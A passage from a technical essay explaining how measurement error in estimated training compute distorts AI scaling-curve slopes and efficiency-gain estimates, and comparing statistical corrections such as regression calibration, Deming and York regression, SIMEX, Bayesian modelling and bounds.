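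The lost slope moves into the date coefficient. Recorded compute still grows by g a year on average, because the errors have nothing to do with date. Capability along this trend still rises by d + b × g points a year, and the fitted coefficients must add up to the same total. If the fitted slope falls to b × reliability, the fitted date coefficient must rise to

d + b × (1 − reliability) × g

Carroll and Ruppert give the same formula for any explanatory variable that is measured without error but correlated with a mismeasured one. In the invented example, d is 5 and g is 0.65. With a reliability of 0.73, the slope falls from 10 to 7.3 and the date coefficient rises from 5 to about 6.8. The estimated efficiency gain is the date coefficient divided by the slope, so both errors inflate it. It rises from 0.5 to 0.92 orders of magnitude a year, or from 3.2-fold to about 8.4-fold a year.

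The next table gives results for other error sizes. Spread here means only the spread in r, the differences in compute that date doesn't explain.

| Confidence class | Spread of r | Fitted slope | Fitted date coefficient | Implied yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | any | 10 | 5 | 3.2-fold |
| Confident | 1 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 4.0-fold |
| Likely | 1 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 8.4-fold |
| Speculative | 1 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 29-fold |
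| Confident | 0.5 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 8.4-fold |
| Likely | 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 158-fold |

An analyst would probably notice that an estimate of 158-fold is absurd. An estimate of 8.4-fold is more likely to mislead because it looks believable but is wrong by a factor of 2.7.

Classical error can even create an apparent efficiency gain where there was none. If d were zero, the regression with a reliability of 0.73 would still give a date coefficient of about 1.8 points a year, or a 1.7-fold yearly gain in efficiency. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists as a common misperception the belief that such errors can only weaken associations. The usual significance test does not detect the problem, and a larger sample makes the false result look more certain.

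### What the result assumes

The formulas above hold only if release dates are accurate and errors in log compute are unrelated to true compute, to release date and to how well a model performs for its compute and date. The errors don't have to average zero. If every estimate were three times too high, all the points would move right by 0.48 orders of magnitude, and only the constant a would change.

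Carroll and Ruppert call an error nondifferential if the recorded value adds no information about the outcome once the true value is known. They warn that nobody can test this without true values for at least some of the cases, and outsiders have almost no true compute values for closed frontier models.

The regression also assumes that a model's residual is unrelated to its true compute. That assumption could fail even if every developer published exact figures. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling law with a date term to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. As in the regression here, they calculated the efficiency gain by dividing a date coefficient by a scale coefficient, and they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months.

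Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers choose the size of a training run after seeing how good their methods are. If the companies with the best methods also have the most data, the regression attributes some of the gains from better methods to scale. But a company with better methods may need less data to lead, in which case the regression understates the effect of scale. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, with less compute than outsiders thought, which would fit the second case.

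Whitfill simulated the problem using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. With a true efficiency gain of 45% a year, the estimated gain was 93% when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of methods was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. He cautions that the exact numbers depend on how much variation in methods he assumed.

Classical error in compute affects the fitted slope in the same way as Whitfill's negative correlation between compute and efficiency. Overestimating a model's compute makes the model look less efficient, so high recorded compute goes with low apparent efficiency. Substituting the measurement error, with its sign reversed, for the residual in Whitfill's bias formula gives the same 8.4-fold gain as in the table.

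This makes it hard to tell from a flat slope alone which of the two problems is present. Whitfill notes that Ho and colleagues' exponent for the amount of training data is about 0.04, against about 0.37 in controlled experiments. He suggests, as a first pass, that progress could therefore be overstated ninefold. Classical error could explain the gap only if the reliability were about 0.11, meaning that the variance of the errors was more than eight times that of the real differences. That seems unlikely, because Ho and colleagues used only models with available figures for parameters and training data. Selection is a more plausible explanation, though Whitfill allows for many others, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

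### Berkson error

Some errors leave the slope alone. In the Berkson model, the true value scatters around the recorded one:

x = w + v

Here v is independent of w, whereas classical error is independent of x. The course notes *Highlights / Key Concepts in NKNW4 Chapter 4* (1999) use a thermostat as an example. An experimenter sets it to 22 °C and writes down 22, but the actual temperature differs a little each time. The experimenter chose the setting without knowing the deviation, so high settings are no more likely than low ones to be overestimates.

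Substituting w + v for x in the capability equation gives

capability = a + b × w + ( b × v + e )

The extra term b × v is unrelated to w, so it adds scatter without changing the slope. In the invented example, Berkson error with a standard deviation of 0.61 orders of magnitude adds scatter with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. The forecaster needs more models to get the same precision, but the fitted slope is still 10 on average.

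Carroll and Ruppert suggest asking how the recorded value was obtained. If someone measured the individual case and could repeat the measurement with a different error, the error is probably classical. If someone assigned a nominal value, such as a group average, the error is probably Berkson. Some errors are a mix of both.

The distinction matters when an analyst fills in a typical value. Suppose a developer's mid-sized models average 25 on the log scale, and the analyst records 25 for all of them. Their true values scatter around 25, which is Berkson error. But if the regression includes date, the deviations must also be unrelated to date. If the developer's true compute grew by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year while the recorded value stayed at 25, these models would seem to gain 11.5 points a year at constant compute. Only 5 of those points would come from better methods. The value the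 analyst fills in therefore has to reflect the model's release date as well as its developer.

### Errors shared by one developer's models

An error shared by all of one developer's models tilts the whole line if those models are at one end of the compute range.

Suppose a sample is split evenly between open-weight models averaging 10²⁴ FLOP and one closed developer's models averaging 10²⁶ FLOP. Each group has a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude, all models have the same release date, and the true slope is 10. The fitted slope is 8.3 if every compute estimate for the closed models is three times too high, and 12.2 if every one is three times too low. The slope within each group is still 10, so the distortion comes entirely from the error in the gap between the groups.

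Independent errors would flatten the slope whether individual estimates were too high or too low, but the effect of a shared error depends more on its direction. Collecting twice as many models from both groups would narrow the reported confidence interval around 8.3 without moving the slope any closer to the correct value of 10.

Radiation researchers have the same problem when they reconstruct people's exposure decades later. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* (Stram, Preston and colleagues, 2015) discusses a study of thyroid disease near the Hanford nuclear site in the United States. Nobody knew exactly how much radioactive iodine the site had released, and any error in that amount affected everyone's estimated dose. People who drank local milk shared further uncertainties. A computer program therefore generated 100 possible sets of doses for the participants.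 Each set used new values for the uncertain quantities, with the same value of a shared quantity applied to everyone it affected.

Stram and colleagues show that using each person's average simulated dose leaves the estimated slope unbiased, if the simulations correctly describe what researchers know about the true doses. But ignoring the shared errors makes the confidence intervals too narrow, often most of all at the upper end. A test of whether dose has any effect remains valid, but the narrow intervals are a concern for forecasters, who already know that compute has an effect and want to know how large it is.

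On a log scale, an error that multiplies every compute estimate by the same factor changes the fitted constant but not the slope. Errors that affect some developers and not others can change the slope. Outsiders' estimates may also be systematically too high or too low, as Kaplan's remark about the Claude models suggests. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that some models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier of capability. A wrong compute figure for one of these models has a large effect on the slope.

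The error might differ between Claude models. In the thread that backslashN started, Nesov guesses that Anthropic's statement applies to Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5, while Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 could have used more. Suppose an outsider records 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for an Opus model that used 7 × 10²⁵, and correctly records 10²⁷ for a larger Claude model. The true gap is 1.15 orders of magnitude, but the recorded gap is 0.52. If the true slope were 10, a line fitted to these two models alone would have a slope of 22. The slope is too steep, rather than too flat as in the previous example, because the overestimated model is the smaller of the two.

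### Errors that grow towards the frontier

Compute figures are usually more reliable for small open-weight models than for closed frontier models. Suppose the same two groups as above instead have independent errors that average zero, with "Confident" errors in the open-weight estimates and "Speculative" errors in the frontier estimates. A line fitted to all the models then has a slope of 7.3, compared with 2.3 for the frontier models alone.

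The true slope is 10 in both groups, and the apparent slowdown at the frontier comes entirely from the worse data there. Before concluding that returns to compute are diminishing, a forecaster should check whether the compute figures became less reliable over the same range.

Estimates can also drift over time, for example if they leave out reinforcement learning while its share of compute grows. If that share rises from 1% to 50% over three years, estimated compute falls behind true compute by about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. If the drift depends only on date, b is unaffected and all the missing growth goes into the date coefficient. In the invented example, that coefficient rises from 5 to 6, and the implied efficiency gain rises from 3.2-fold to 4.0-fold a year. Compute estimates that rise too fast lower the date coefficient and understate efficiency gains.

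### Estimates that depend on performance

People who estimate a closed model's compute usually know how well it performs, and may raise their estimate if it is surprisingly good. The error is then differential, because it depends on the outcome the regression is supposed to explain.

Suppose the true compute of frontier models from the same date has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and each order of magnitude adds 10 points to a model's score. Scores also deviate from this scaling curve, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If estimators attribute half of each deviation to compute, they raise their estimate by 0.25 orders of magnitude, or about 1.8-fold, for a model 5 points above the curve, and lower it by the same factor for a model 5 points below. The fitted slope is then 12 points per order of magnitude instead of 10. The adjustment also moves the points closer to a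 line, which makes the estimates look more accurate than they are.

When estimators attribute the whole deviation to compute, as they do if they read compute off a curve fitted to other models, the result is circular because every point falls exactly on that curve. If the curve had a slope of 8, so will the new regression, even though the true slope is 10. Efficiency gains also disappear, because the estimates count them as extra compute. This is why Epoch AI tells analysts to exclude benchmark-based compute estimates from such studies.

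Excluding estimates explicitly based on benchmarks may not solve the problem. An estimator who starts from hardware or prices still has to choose plausible values for the unknown quantities, and may choose ones that make a strong model look large. This would be hard to detect afterwards, because different combinations of assumptions can fit the same public evidence.

### Curves that bend

When the relation between compute and capability is curved, errors in compute also change its apparent shape. Suppose capability rises by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute up to 10²⁶ FLOP and then stays flat. A model recorded at 10²⁶ FLOP may have used more or less compute than that, so the average score at that recorded value mixes models on the slope with models on the plateau.

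If the models cover a wide range of compute evenly and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.61, the apparent slope falls gradually. It is 7.9 at a recorded compute of 10^25.5 FLOP, 5 at 10^26 and 2.1 at 10^26.5. A forecaster would see a gentle slowdown that began well before 10^26 FLOP and continued after it. The plateau would still appear at much higher compute, but frontier data might not extend that far.

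Berkson error leaves the fitted slope unbiased only if the relationship is a straight line, and benchmark scores in per cent follow a curve. Suppose that a benchmark's logit rises by 4 for each tenfold increase in compute, so that one such increase takes a model from 12% to 88%. With Berkson errors of 0.61 orders of magnitude, a sigmoid fitted to the raw scores has a slope of only about 2.3, and the same rise seems to need 1.75 orders of magnitude of compute instead of one. Taking the logit of each model's score before fitting a straight line avoids this bias, provided that the scores aren't too close to 0% or 100%.

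Logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes, has no exact formula for the attenuation caused by classical error. According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, the reliability ratio is still a good approximation when the error is small or the effect is modest. The effect is not modest when a benchmark goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved within one order of magnitude of compute.

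### The likely errors of each estimation method

The method behind a compute figure gives some indication of which of these errors to expect.

| Source of the figure | Likely error | Effect on a straight-line slope |
|---|---|---|
| Published parameters and training tokens | Small, apart from differences in what counts as training compute | Usually small |
| Known hardware and running time, assumed utilization | Mostly Berkson | Small |
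| Guessed hardware and running time | Classical, with a shared part for each developer | Too flat, but the shared part can go either way |
| Prices and speed | Shared by each developer's models | Either way |
| Factual recall or memorized text | Classical or Berkson, with a shared part for each developer | Depends on the calibration |
| Benchmark scores | Rises with performance | Too steep, or copied from the reference curve |

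The hardware method can produce Berkson error because the estimator assigns a nominal utilization, such as 40%, and the true value scatters around it. This error doesn't bias the slope as long as true utilization is unrelated to the size of the run. If larger runs lose more time to communication between chips, their compute is overestimated and the slope is too flat. When the number of chips comes from rumours, each rumour is more like a noisy reading of the true number, so the error is closer to classical.

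For model size, the type of error depends on the direction in which the analyst fits the calibration line. Nikolić fits the logarithm of size as a function of a memorization score, so a fitted value is the average for models with that score. The error is then Berkson error if the closed models resemble the open-weight ones he used for calibration. If an analyst instead fits the score as a function of size and reads the line backwards, noise in the score becomes classical error in size. In Li's test, refusals add an error that a developer's models share, making them look too small. If those models are at the frontier and the analyst treats the test's lower bounds on size as estimates, the slope will tend to be too steep.

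A database that combines several methods also combines their errors. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a similar mixture in a study of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The researchers had noisy measurements for some people, which gave classical error, and used the area's average for the rest, which gave Berkson error.

In the invented example, suppose all models have the same release date and their true compute has a spread of 1 order of magnitude. Half the compute figures have classical error and half have Berkson error, both with a standard deviation of 0.61. The fitted slope is 8.2. An analyst who assumed all the errors were classical would expect attenuation by a factor of 0.73 and divide 8.2 by 0.73 to get 11.2, which is too steep.

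## Correcting the slope for known or suspected error

Correcting an attenuated slope always requires information beyond the scores and the compute estimates, usually a figure for the size of the errors in compute. Without it, a steep line with large errors fits the data as well as a shallower line with none.

This comparison of the corrections uses the invented example, with all models released on the same date. The true slope is 10 index points per tenfold increase in compute, and true log compute has a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude. The compute estimates have classical errors with a standard deviation of 0.61 orders of magnitude, as in Epoch AI's "Likely" class. Among models with equal compute, capability has a standard deviation of 4.7 points. An ordinary regression then gives a slope of 7.3 and an R² of 0.60.

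### Why the data cannot determine the slope

Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, consider a straight-line relation between two variables that are both observed with error. If the true values and the errors are normally distributed, so are the observed values, and five numbers (two means, two variances and a covariance) describe them completely. The analyst has at least six unknowns: the line's intercept and slope, the mean and variance of true log compute, the variance of the errors in compute, and the variance of the scatter in capability. Collecting data on more models makes the five numbers more precise, but five numbers can't determine all the unknowns.

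Each row of the following table would produce exactly the same five numbers.

| Slope | Errors in log compute, standard deviation | Scatter among models with equal compute, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 points |
| 10 | 0.61 | 4.7 points |
| 12.2 | 0.74 | 0 |

If the errors in compute may also be correlated with the scatter in capability, as Koopmans and Reiersol allow, the data are consistent with any slope, even a negative one.

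The slope can be identified if true log compute isn't normally distributed. With normal errors, and writing w and y for a model's recorded log compute and capability, each measured from its average,

b = mean of (w × y²) / mean of (w² × y)

Normal errors add nothing to either average, so any lopsidedness must come from the true values. Reiersol (1950), in *Identifiability of a Linear Relation between Variables Which Are Subject to Error*, gives the full conditions. AI models may well meet them, since a database tends to contain many small models and a few huge ones. But a few dozen models give only a rough estimate of these averages, and a bend in the scaling curve would also make the data lopsided. *Higher Moment Estimators for Linear Regression Models With Errors in the Variables* proposes improved estimators of this type and describes most earlier ones as quite erratic. In practice, an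 outsider needs a known error variance, a second compute estimate with independent errors, or some other variable that tracks true compute.

### Regression calibration

Regression calibration requires the error variance, and classical errors that are unrelated to capability. In its simplest form, the analyst works out the reliability ratio and divides the fitted slope by it:

reliability = (1.37 − 0.37) / 1.37 = 0.73

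corrected slope = 7.3 / 0.73 = 10

Here 1.37 is the variance of recorded log compute and 0.37 is the error variance.

The correction makes the slope less precise. With 50 models, the uncorrected slope has a standard error of 0.85 and a 95% interval of 5.6 to 8.9, which excludes the true value. Dividing the standard error by the reliability, 0.73, raises it to 1.2. But with 50 models, the variance of recorded compute is known only to within about 20%, so the reliability has a standard error of about 0.05, even if the error variance is exactly right. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) combines the two uncertainties with the delta method, an approximation that adds their contributions to the variance. This raises the corrected slope's standard error to 1.4 and gives a 95% interval of 7.3 to 12.7.

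Alternatively, the analyst can replace each compute estimate with the expected true value and run the regression on those:

expected value = average + reliability × (recorded value − average)

If the average model is at 10²⁴ FLOP, a model recorded at 10²⁶ moves to 10^25.46, or 2.9 × 10²⁵. The slope is again 10. This version takes more work, but each model's reliability can be set according to its confidence class. *Addressing Confounding and Continuous Exposure Measurement Error Using Corrected Score Functions* (2024) notes that the exact expected value can be hard to calculate. Analysts commonly use a linear approximation like this one.

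Keogh and White stress that the calibration must include the regression's other explanatory variables. Here that means release date, so the average in the formula should be the average for each model's release date. Suppose models are released evenly over three years, compute grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, and true compute has a spread of 1 around that trend. An analyst who ignores date and moves every estimate towards the overall average gets a slope of 9.3 but leaves the date coefficient at 6.8 instead of 5. The implied yearly efficiency gain is then 5.3-fold instead of the true 3.2-fold.

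Correcting frontier models' compute estimates requires similar care. In the earlier sample, open-weight models average 10²⁴ FLOP and closed models, whose estimates are "Speculative", average 10²⁶. Moving a closed model recorded at 10²⁶ towards the overall average would put it at 10^25.6, even though 10²⁶ is already the average for closed models.

Linda Nab and Rolf Groenwold tested the method on simulated medical data in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*. Given the right error variance, it was unbiased whenever the reliability was at least 0.33. With only 125 people, however, the corrected estimates had a higher mean squared error than the uncorrected ones (0.026 against 0.015), because the added variance outweighed the bias removed. This is less of a concern for scaling curves, because the simulated explanatory variables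 accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the outcome. With 50 models in the invented example, the correction lowers the mean squared error of the slope from about 8 to about 2.

### Deming and York regression

Deming regression treats both variables as noisy. The analyst has to supply k, the variance of the scatter in capability divided by the variance of the errors in log compute. The slope is then

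b = ( D + √( D² + 4 × k × cov(w, y)² ) ) / ( 2 × cov(w, y) )

where D = var(y) − k × var(w). In the invented example var(w) is 1.37, var(y) is 122, cov(w, y) is 10 and k is 4.7² / 0.61², or about 59. The result is 10.

Analysts can easily choose k badly. The lecture notes *Latent Variables* derive the case of equal variances, but using it here would treat an error of one index point as equal to an error of one order of magnitude, and would give a slope of 12.2. A subtler mistake is to count only benchmark noise as scatter in capability, because models with equal compute also differ when some developers have better recipes. If benchmark noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this mistake gives a slope of 11.9.

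York regression, named after the geophysicist Derek York, gives each model its own error variances. It finds the a and b that minimize the sum, over all models, of

( capability − a − b × recorded log compute )² / ( σ² + b² × τ² )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's scatter in capability and τ that of its error in log compute. The slope b appears in the denominator because an error in compute moves a point further from a steep line than from a flat one. Because the weights depend on the slope, a program starts with a trial slope, calculates the weights, improves the slope and repeats until the slope stops changing. According to Hey and Hey (1960), in *Fitting ν Linear Relations to n Variables all liable to Error*, W. E. Deming's own 1943 procedure for points with different errors did not account for this dependence and so amounted to a weighted regression, which does not correct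 the attenuation.

York regression needs no assumption about how true compute varies between models, so there is no need to choose an average to move the estimates towards. But it gives frontier models little influence, because their compute estimates are less certain. At a slope of 10, one model with a "Confident" estimate counts as much as 1.9 "Likely" or 3.4 "Speculative" ones. This weighting is statistically efficient if a single straight line holds across the whole range, but if the curve bends near the frontier, the fit will mostly describe smaller models. The method also assumes that errors are independent between models, so it doesn't correct an error shared by one developer's models.

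### SIMEX

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) estimates what the slope would be without error in the compute data by adding more error and tracking how the slope changes. The analyst adds random noise to the log compute figures, with variance equal to a chosen multiple of the error variance, and refits the curve. Nab and Groenwold used multiples of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and averaged 100 repetitions at each. The analyst then plots the slope against the multiple and extends the trend back to −1. This point corresponds to no error because the original data, at 0, already contain one times the error variance.

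In the invented example, the slope is 7.29 with no added noise, 5.73 with one extra unit of error variance and 4.73 with two. A quadratic through these three points gives

3 × 7.29 − 3 × 5.73 + 4.73 = 9.4

Extrapolating to −1 with a straight line would give a slope of only 8.5. The true slope there is 10, because 1/slope rises linearly by 0.037 for each unit of added error variance, from 0.100 at −1 to 0.137 at 0 and 0.174 at 1. *Measurement Error in Nutritional Epidemiology* (2020) recommends quadratic over linear extrapolation, and says that SIMEX converges on the right answer if the extrapolation has the correct form and the error variance is known. The quadratic works well for small errors but poorly for large ones.

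| Class of every estimate | Slope with 0, 1 and 2 extra units | Quadratic extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 9.2, 8.5, 7.9 | 10.0 |
| Likely | 7.3, 5.7, 4.7 | 9.4 |
| Speculative | 5.5, 3.8, 2.9 | 8.0 |

Nab and Groenwold saw the same pattern in their simulations, where SIMEX was biased once the reliability fell below 0.8. They recommend regression calibration instead. That is good advice for a straight line, since the correct form of the SIMEX extrapolation amounts to dividing the slope by the reliability anyway. SIMEX is more useful when no simple formula exists, for example when an analyst fits a sigmoid to raw benchmark scores. It can also handle estimates of mixed quality, if the variance of the noise added to each model's estimate is proportional to that estimate's error variance.

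### A Bayesian model of true compute

A Bayesian model treats each AI model's true compute as an unknown to be estimated along with the slope. Shaw, Gustafson and colleagues, in *STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables*, discuss Bayesian adjustment among the more complex methods. For AI model i from developer j, a suitable version has three equations:

capabilityᵢ = a + b × xᵢ + d × dateᵢ + eᵢ

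wᵢ = xᵢ + sⱼ + uᵢ

xᵢ = mⱼ + g × dateᵢ + rᵢ

The top line is the scaling curve, where x is true log compute and e is scatter in capability. The middle line describes the estimate w, which contains an error s shared by all of the developer's models and an error u specific to each model. The bottom line describes the training runs, where each developer has a typical size m, compute grows by g a year, and individual runs deviate from the trend by r.

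The analyst assumes that e, s, u and r each follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation of u is 0.30, 0.61 or 0.91, depending on the confidence class. The analyst has to choose the standard deviation of s. A value of 0.3, for example, allows a shared error of up to a factor of three in either direction with 90% probability. If the developer published its compute, s is zero. The remaining unknowns get broad prior distributions, which are ranges of plausible values set before looking at the data. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of all the unknowns in proportion to how well they fit both the data and the priors. The spread of b across these draws measures the remaining uncertainty in b, and each draw can be extrapolated to give a forecast.

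The draws also contain revised compute figures. For example, suppose a model is recorded at 10²⁶ FLOP, but its score is typical of 10²⁵ and similar models average 10²⁴. If the slope and the average are known, the revised estimate is 10^25.2, with a standard deviation of 0.35 orders of magnitude. Using such figures in a new regression would be circular, because the revision already uses the model's score.

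Shared errors are hard to detect from scores alone. Suppose one developer's compute is overestimated 3.2-fold, but its methods are worth 5 extra points at any given compute. The two effects cancel, and its models fall on the same line as everyone else's. This may have happened with Anthropic, since 机器之心 reports that McCandlish said people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. His remark would justify giving s a positive average for Anthropic, but the size of that average is a matter of judgement.

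If the analyst also gives each developer's line its own height, to allow for differences in recipes, the shared error can't be separated from that height. The slope then depends on comparisons between models from the same developer. A shared error doesn't distort these comparisons, but they cover a narrower range of compute, so individual errors distort the slope more. The Bayesian model includes this uncertainty in the forecast if the chosen standard deviations are realistic.

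### A second estimate or an instrument

An analyst can work out the error variance from a second compute estimate for the same models, if its errors are independent of those in the original. Keogh and White explain that the slope from regressing one estimate on the other gives the reliability directly. In the invented example that slope would be 0.73, so the analyst could correct 7.3 to 10 without knowing the error variance beforehand.

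Public compute estimates are rarely independent in this sense. Two estimators may start from the same news report about a company's chips, assume the same utilization and check the result against the same prices. If half of the error variance is common to both, the estimates agree more closely than their accuracy justifies, so the reliability appears to be 0.86 and the corrected slope is only 8.4. Keogh and White point out that the correlation between the errors can't be estimated from the repeated measurements alone, so they suggest trying several values for it.

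Combining a hardware estimate with one based on Li's test of factual recall is more promising, because a rumour about chips doesn't affect which facts a model can recall. But the recall test estimates a model's size, and converting size to compute requires the share of its parameters that are active and the number of training tokens, which an estimator might take from the same rumours. Models that recall more facts may also score higher on the benchmarks in the capability index for reasons unrelated to compute.

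Splitting a single test in half doesn't solve the problem. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) separates the error in a predicted variable into model error, which comes from the fitted prediction formula, and measurement noise, which is independent for each case. If two halves of Li's questions were converted to model sizes with the same calibration line, each half would have separate noise from the choice of questions, but both would share any error in the line, and a model's refusal to answer would make both less accurate.

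An instrument is a variable that is related to true compute but unrelated to the errors in the estimates and to everything else that affects capability. The slope is then

b = cov(instrument, capability) / cov(instrument, recorded log compute)

A second compute estimate can serve as an instrument if its errors are independent of the first's. A model's place in its developer's range might also work, since companies often sell small, medium and large versions and outsiders know which is which. The estimated slope would then be the average difference in score between large and small versions, divided by the average difference in recorded log compute. However, distillation could bias this estimate. Suppose the true slope is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the large version used ten times as much compute as the small one. If the small version gains 4 points by learning from the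 large one, the estimated slope is 6. A developer's wealth is also a doubtful instrument, because rich developers may have better methods as well as larger training runs.

### When the error variance is itself a guess

Suppose the analyst thinks the reliability is between 0.5 and 0.8. In the invented example, this means the 90% interval for a compute estimate extends by a factor of between 7 and 23 in either direction, which fairly describes what outsiders know about many closed models. The table adds release date, with a spread of 1 order of magnitude around the trend.

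| Assumed reliability | Corrected slope | Corrected date coefficient | Implied yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 7.3 | 6.8 | 8.4-fold |
| 0.8 | 9.1 | 5.6 | 4.1-fold |
| 0.73 (true) | 10 | 5.0 | 3.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 14.6 | 2.0 | 1.4-fold |

*Measured or Real?* (2026), a paper on noisy measurements computed from AI models, recommends dividing by the upper confidence bound of the reliability, or making no correction if the reliability isn't clearly above zero. This guards against exaggerating a relationship, but it isn't obviously the cautious choice for a forecaster, because a slope that is too flat leads to an overestimate of the efficiency gain.

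An analyst can also bound the slope without any figure for the error variance. Ordinary regression of capability on recorded compute gives 7.3, which would be correct if compute were free of error. The reverse regression, of recorded compute on capability, gives a line that can be turned around to express capability in terms of compute. Its slope is the ordinary slope divided by R²:

7.3 / 0.60 = 12.2

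This would be correct if all the scatter came from errors in compute. If the errors are classical and the scatter comes from both sources, the true slope lies in between. Economists often associate this result with Ragnar Frisch's work in the 1930s, though Erickson, in *Restricting Regression Slopes in the Errors-in-Variables Model by Bounding the Error Correlation*, credits Corrado Gini's work in 1921.

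The bounds rule out the reliability of 0.5 in the table above, because a reliability below R² would require the scatter in capability to have a negative variance. This narrows the range for the slope from 9.1–14.6 to 9.1–12.2. When the regression includes release date, the bounds on the slope stay the same if R² is calculated after removing the effect of date from both variables. The yearly efficiency gain then lies between 2.0-fold and 8.4-fold.

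Fitting only frontier models gives much wider bounds on the slope. With a true spread of 0.5 instead of 1, the R² is 0.21 and the slope could be anywhere from 4.0 to 18.8. These bounds assume a very large sample, so sampling error would widen them further.

Release date may also be a noisy variable. It is public, but the regression should use the date when the developer settled on its methods, and some companies hold finished models back for months. Leamer and Klepper (1984), in *Consistent Sets of Estimates for Regressions with Errors in All Variables*, show what to do if every variable contains error. The analyst runs one regression with each variable as the outcome, then solves each equation for capability. If the coefficients have the same signs in every equation, the true coefficients lie within the region whose corners are these estimates. If the signs differ, the data place no bounds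 on the true coefficients.

For models released evenly over three years, the invented example gives three corners.

| Outcome in the regression | Slope b | Date coefficient d |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Recorded log compute | 12.2 | 3.6 |
| Release date | 3.8 | 18.7 |

All the coefficients are positive, so the triangle bounds the answer, but it is too large to be much use. If models with equal compute and date differed by 9 points instead of 4.7, the slope in the bottom row would turn negative and the bounds would disappear. Leamer and Klepper show that prior limits on the size of the errors can restore the bounds. Here, knowing that release dates are off by a few months at most would exclude the most extreme values. *Consistent Sets of Estimates for Restricted Regressions with Errors in All Variables* (Klepper and Stapleton, 1987) adds that restrictions on the coefficients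 can narrow the set further. If no values satisfy both the restrictions and sufficiently tight limits on error, at least one of those assumptions is wrong.

All of these bounds hold only if the errors in the compute estimates are unrelated to capability. When estimators attribute half of a model's unexplained performance to compute, as in an earlier example, the ordinary regression gives a slope of 12 and the reverse regression gives 13.3, so the true slope of 10 is outside the bounds.

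### Errors that need no correction

If the errors are Berkson errors, the ordinary slope is already 10 on average, and dividing it by 0.73 would raise it to 13.7. Applying the correction for classical error to Berkson error can therefore do as much harm as leaving classical error uncorrected.

Epoch AI's confidence classes don't show whether the errors in its estimates are Berkson or classical. A 90% interval around a recorded value describes where the true value probably lies given the record, which is the form Berkson error takes. If Epoch AI's staff had already moved extreme figures towards what is typical for such a model, the recorded value would be the expected true value, and regression calibration would move it a second time. If they just multiplied a rumoured number of chips by a guessed running time, the error would be mostly classical.

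*Impact of Uncertainties in Exposure Assessment on Estimates of Thyroid Cancer Risk*, a study of the Chernobyl accident, adjusted for both types of error in the radiation doses. It used two versions of regression calibration with slightly different assumptions. One raised the estimated effect of radiation by 8% and the other lowered it by 11%. Both changes were small compared with the statistical uncertainty because the dose errors were modest. Errors in the compute of closed models are much larger, so assuming one type of error rather than the other could matter a good deal more.

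### Practice in AI scaling research

No published AI scaling study appears to have applied any of these corrections to its compute figures. A common alternative is to use only models with good data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) takes the parameter counts of open-weight models from a public leaderboard and adds training-token counts collected by hand from developers' pages and papers. It excludes reasoning models because the data don't capture the compute they use while reasoning, and it excludes most large proprietary models because their figures are unavailable. This avoids most of the attenuation, but the resulting curve must be extrapolated further to reach the frontier.

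The closest thing to an error analysis concerns model size. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 2022 Chinchilla study, which trained over 400 models to find the best balance between parameters and training data. They found that the published parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula, but that this hardly affected the results. They then deliberately distorted the counts to see how much error the results could withstand.

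When Schaeffer and colleagues multiplied every parameter count by the same factor, the exponent for model size barely changed. Random noise lowered it slightly and made it less certain. Adding noise and refitting is the simulation half of SIMEX. The researchers did not need the other half, extrapolating back to zero error, because their original counts were fairly accurate. Stretching the range of sizes, so that large models appeared larger and small ones smaller, had a stronger effect, lowering the exponent in inverse proportion to the stretch. Likewise, if an outsider's overestimates of compute grow steadily towards the frontier, so that recorded log compute covers 1.2 times its true range, the outsider will get a slope of 8.3 instead of 10.

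## Models with no compute figure: dropping them or filling them in

The corrections described so far all start from a compute estimate, however poor, but the newest closed models often have none. Epoch AI's table of capability scores includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from early 2026, but lists no training compute for any of them. An analyst can drop such models from the regression or fill in a value for each.

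### Dropping the undisclosed models

A regression that uses only the models with full data is a complete-case analysis, which most statistical software runs by default. Disclosure can depend on compute and release date without biasing the slope, as long as disclosed and undisclosed models with the same compute and release date are equally capable on average. *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR* (Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) credits this result to a textbook by Roderick Little and Donald Rubin.

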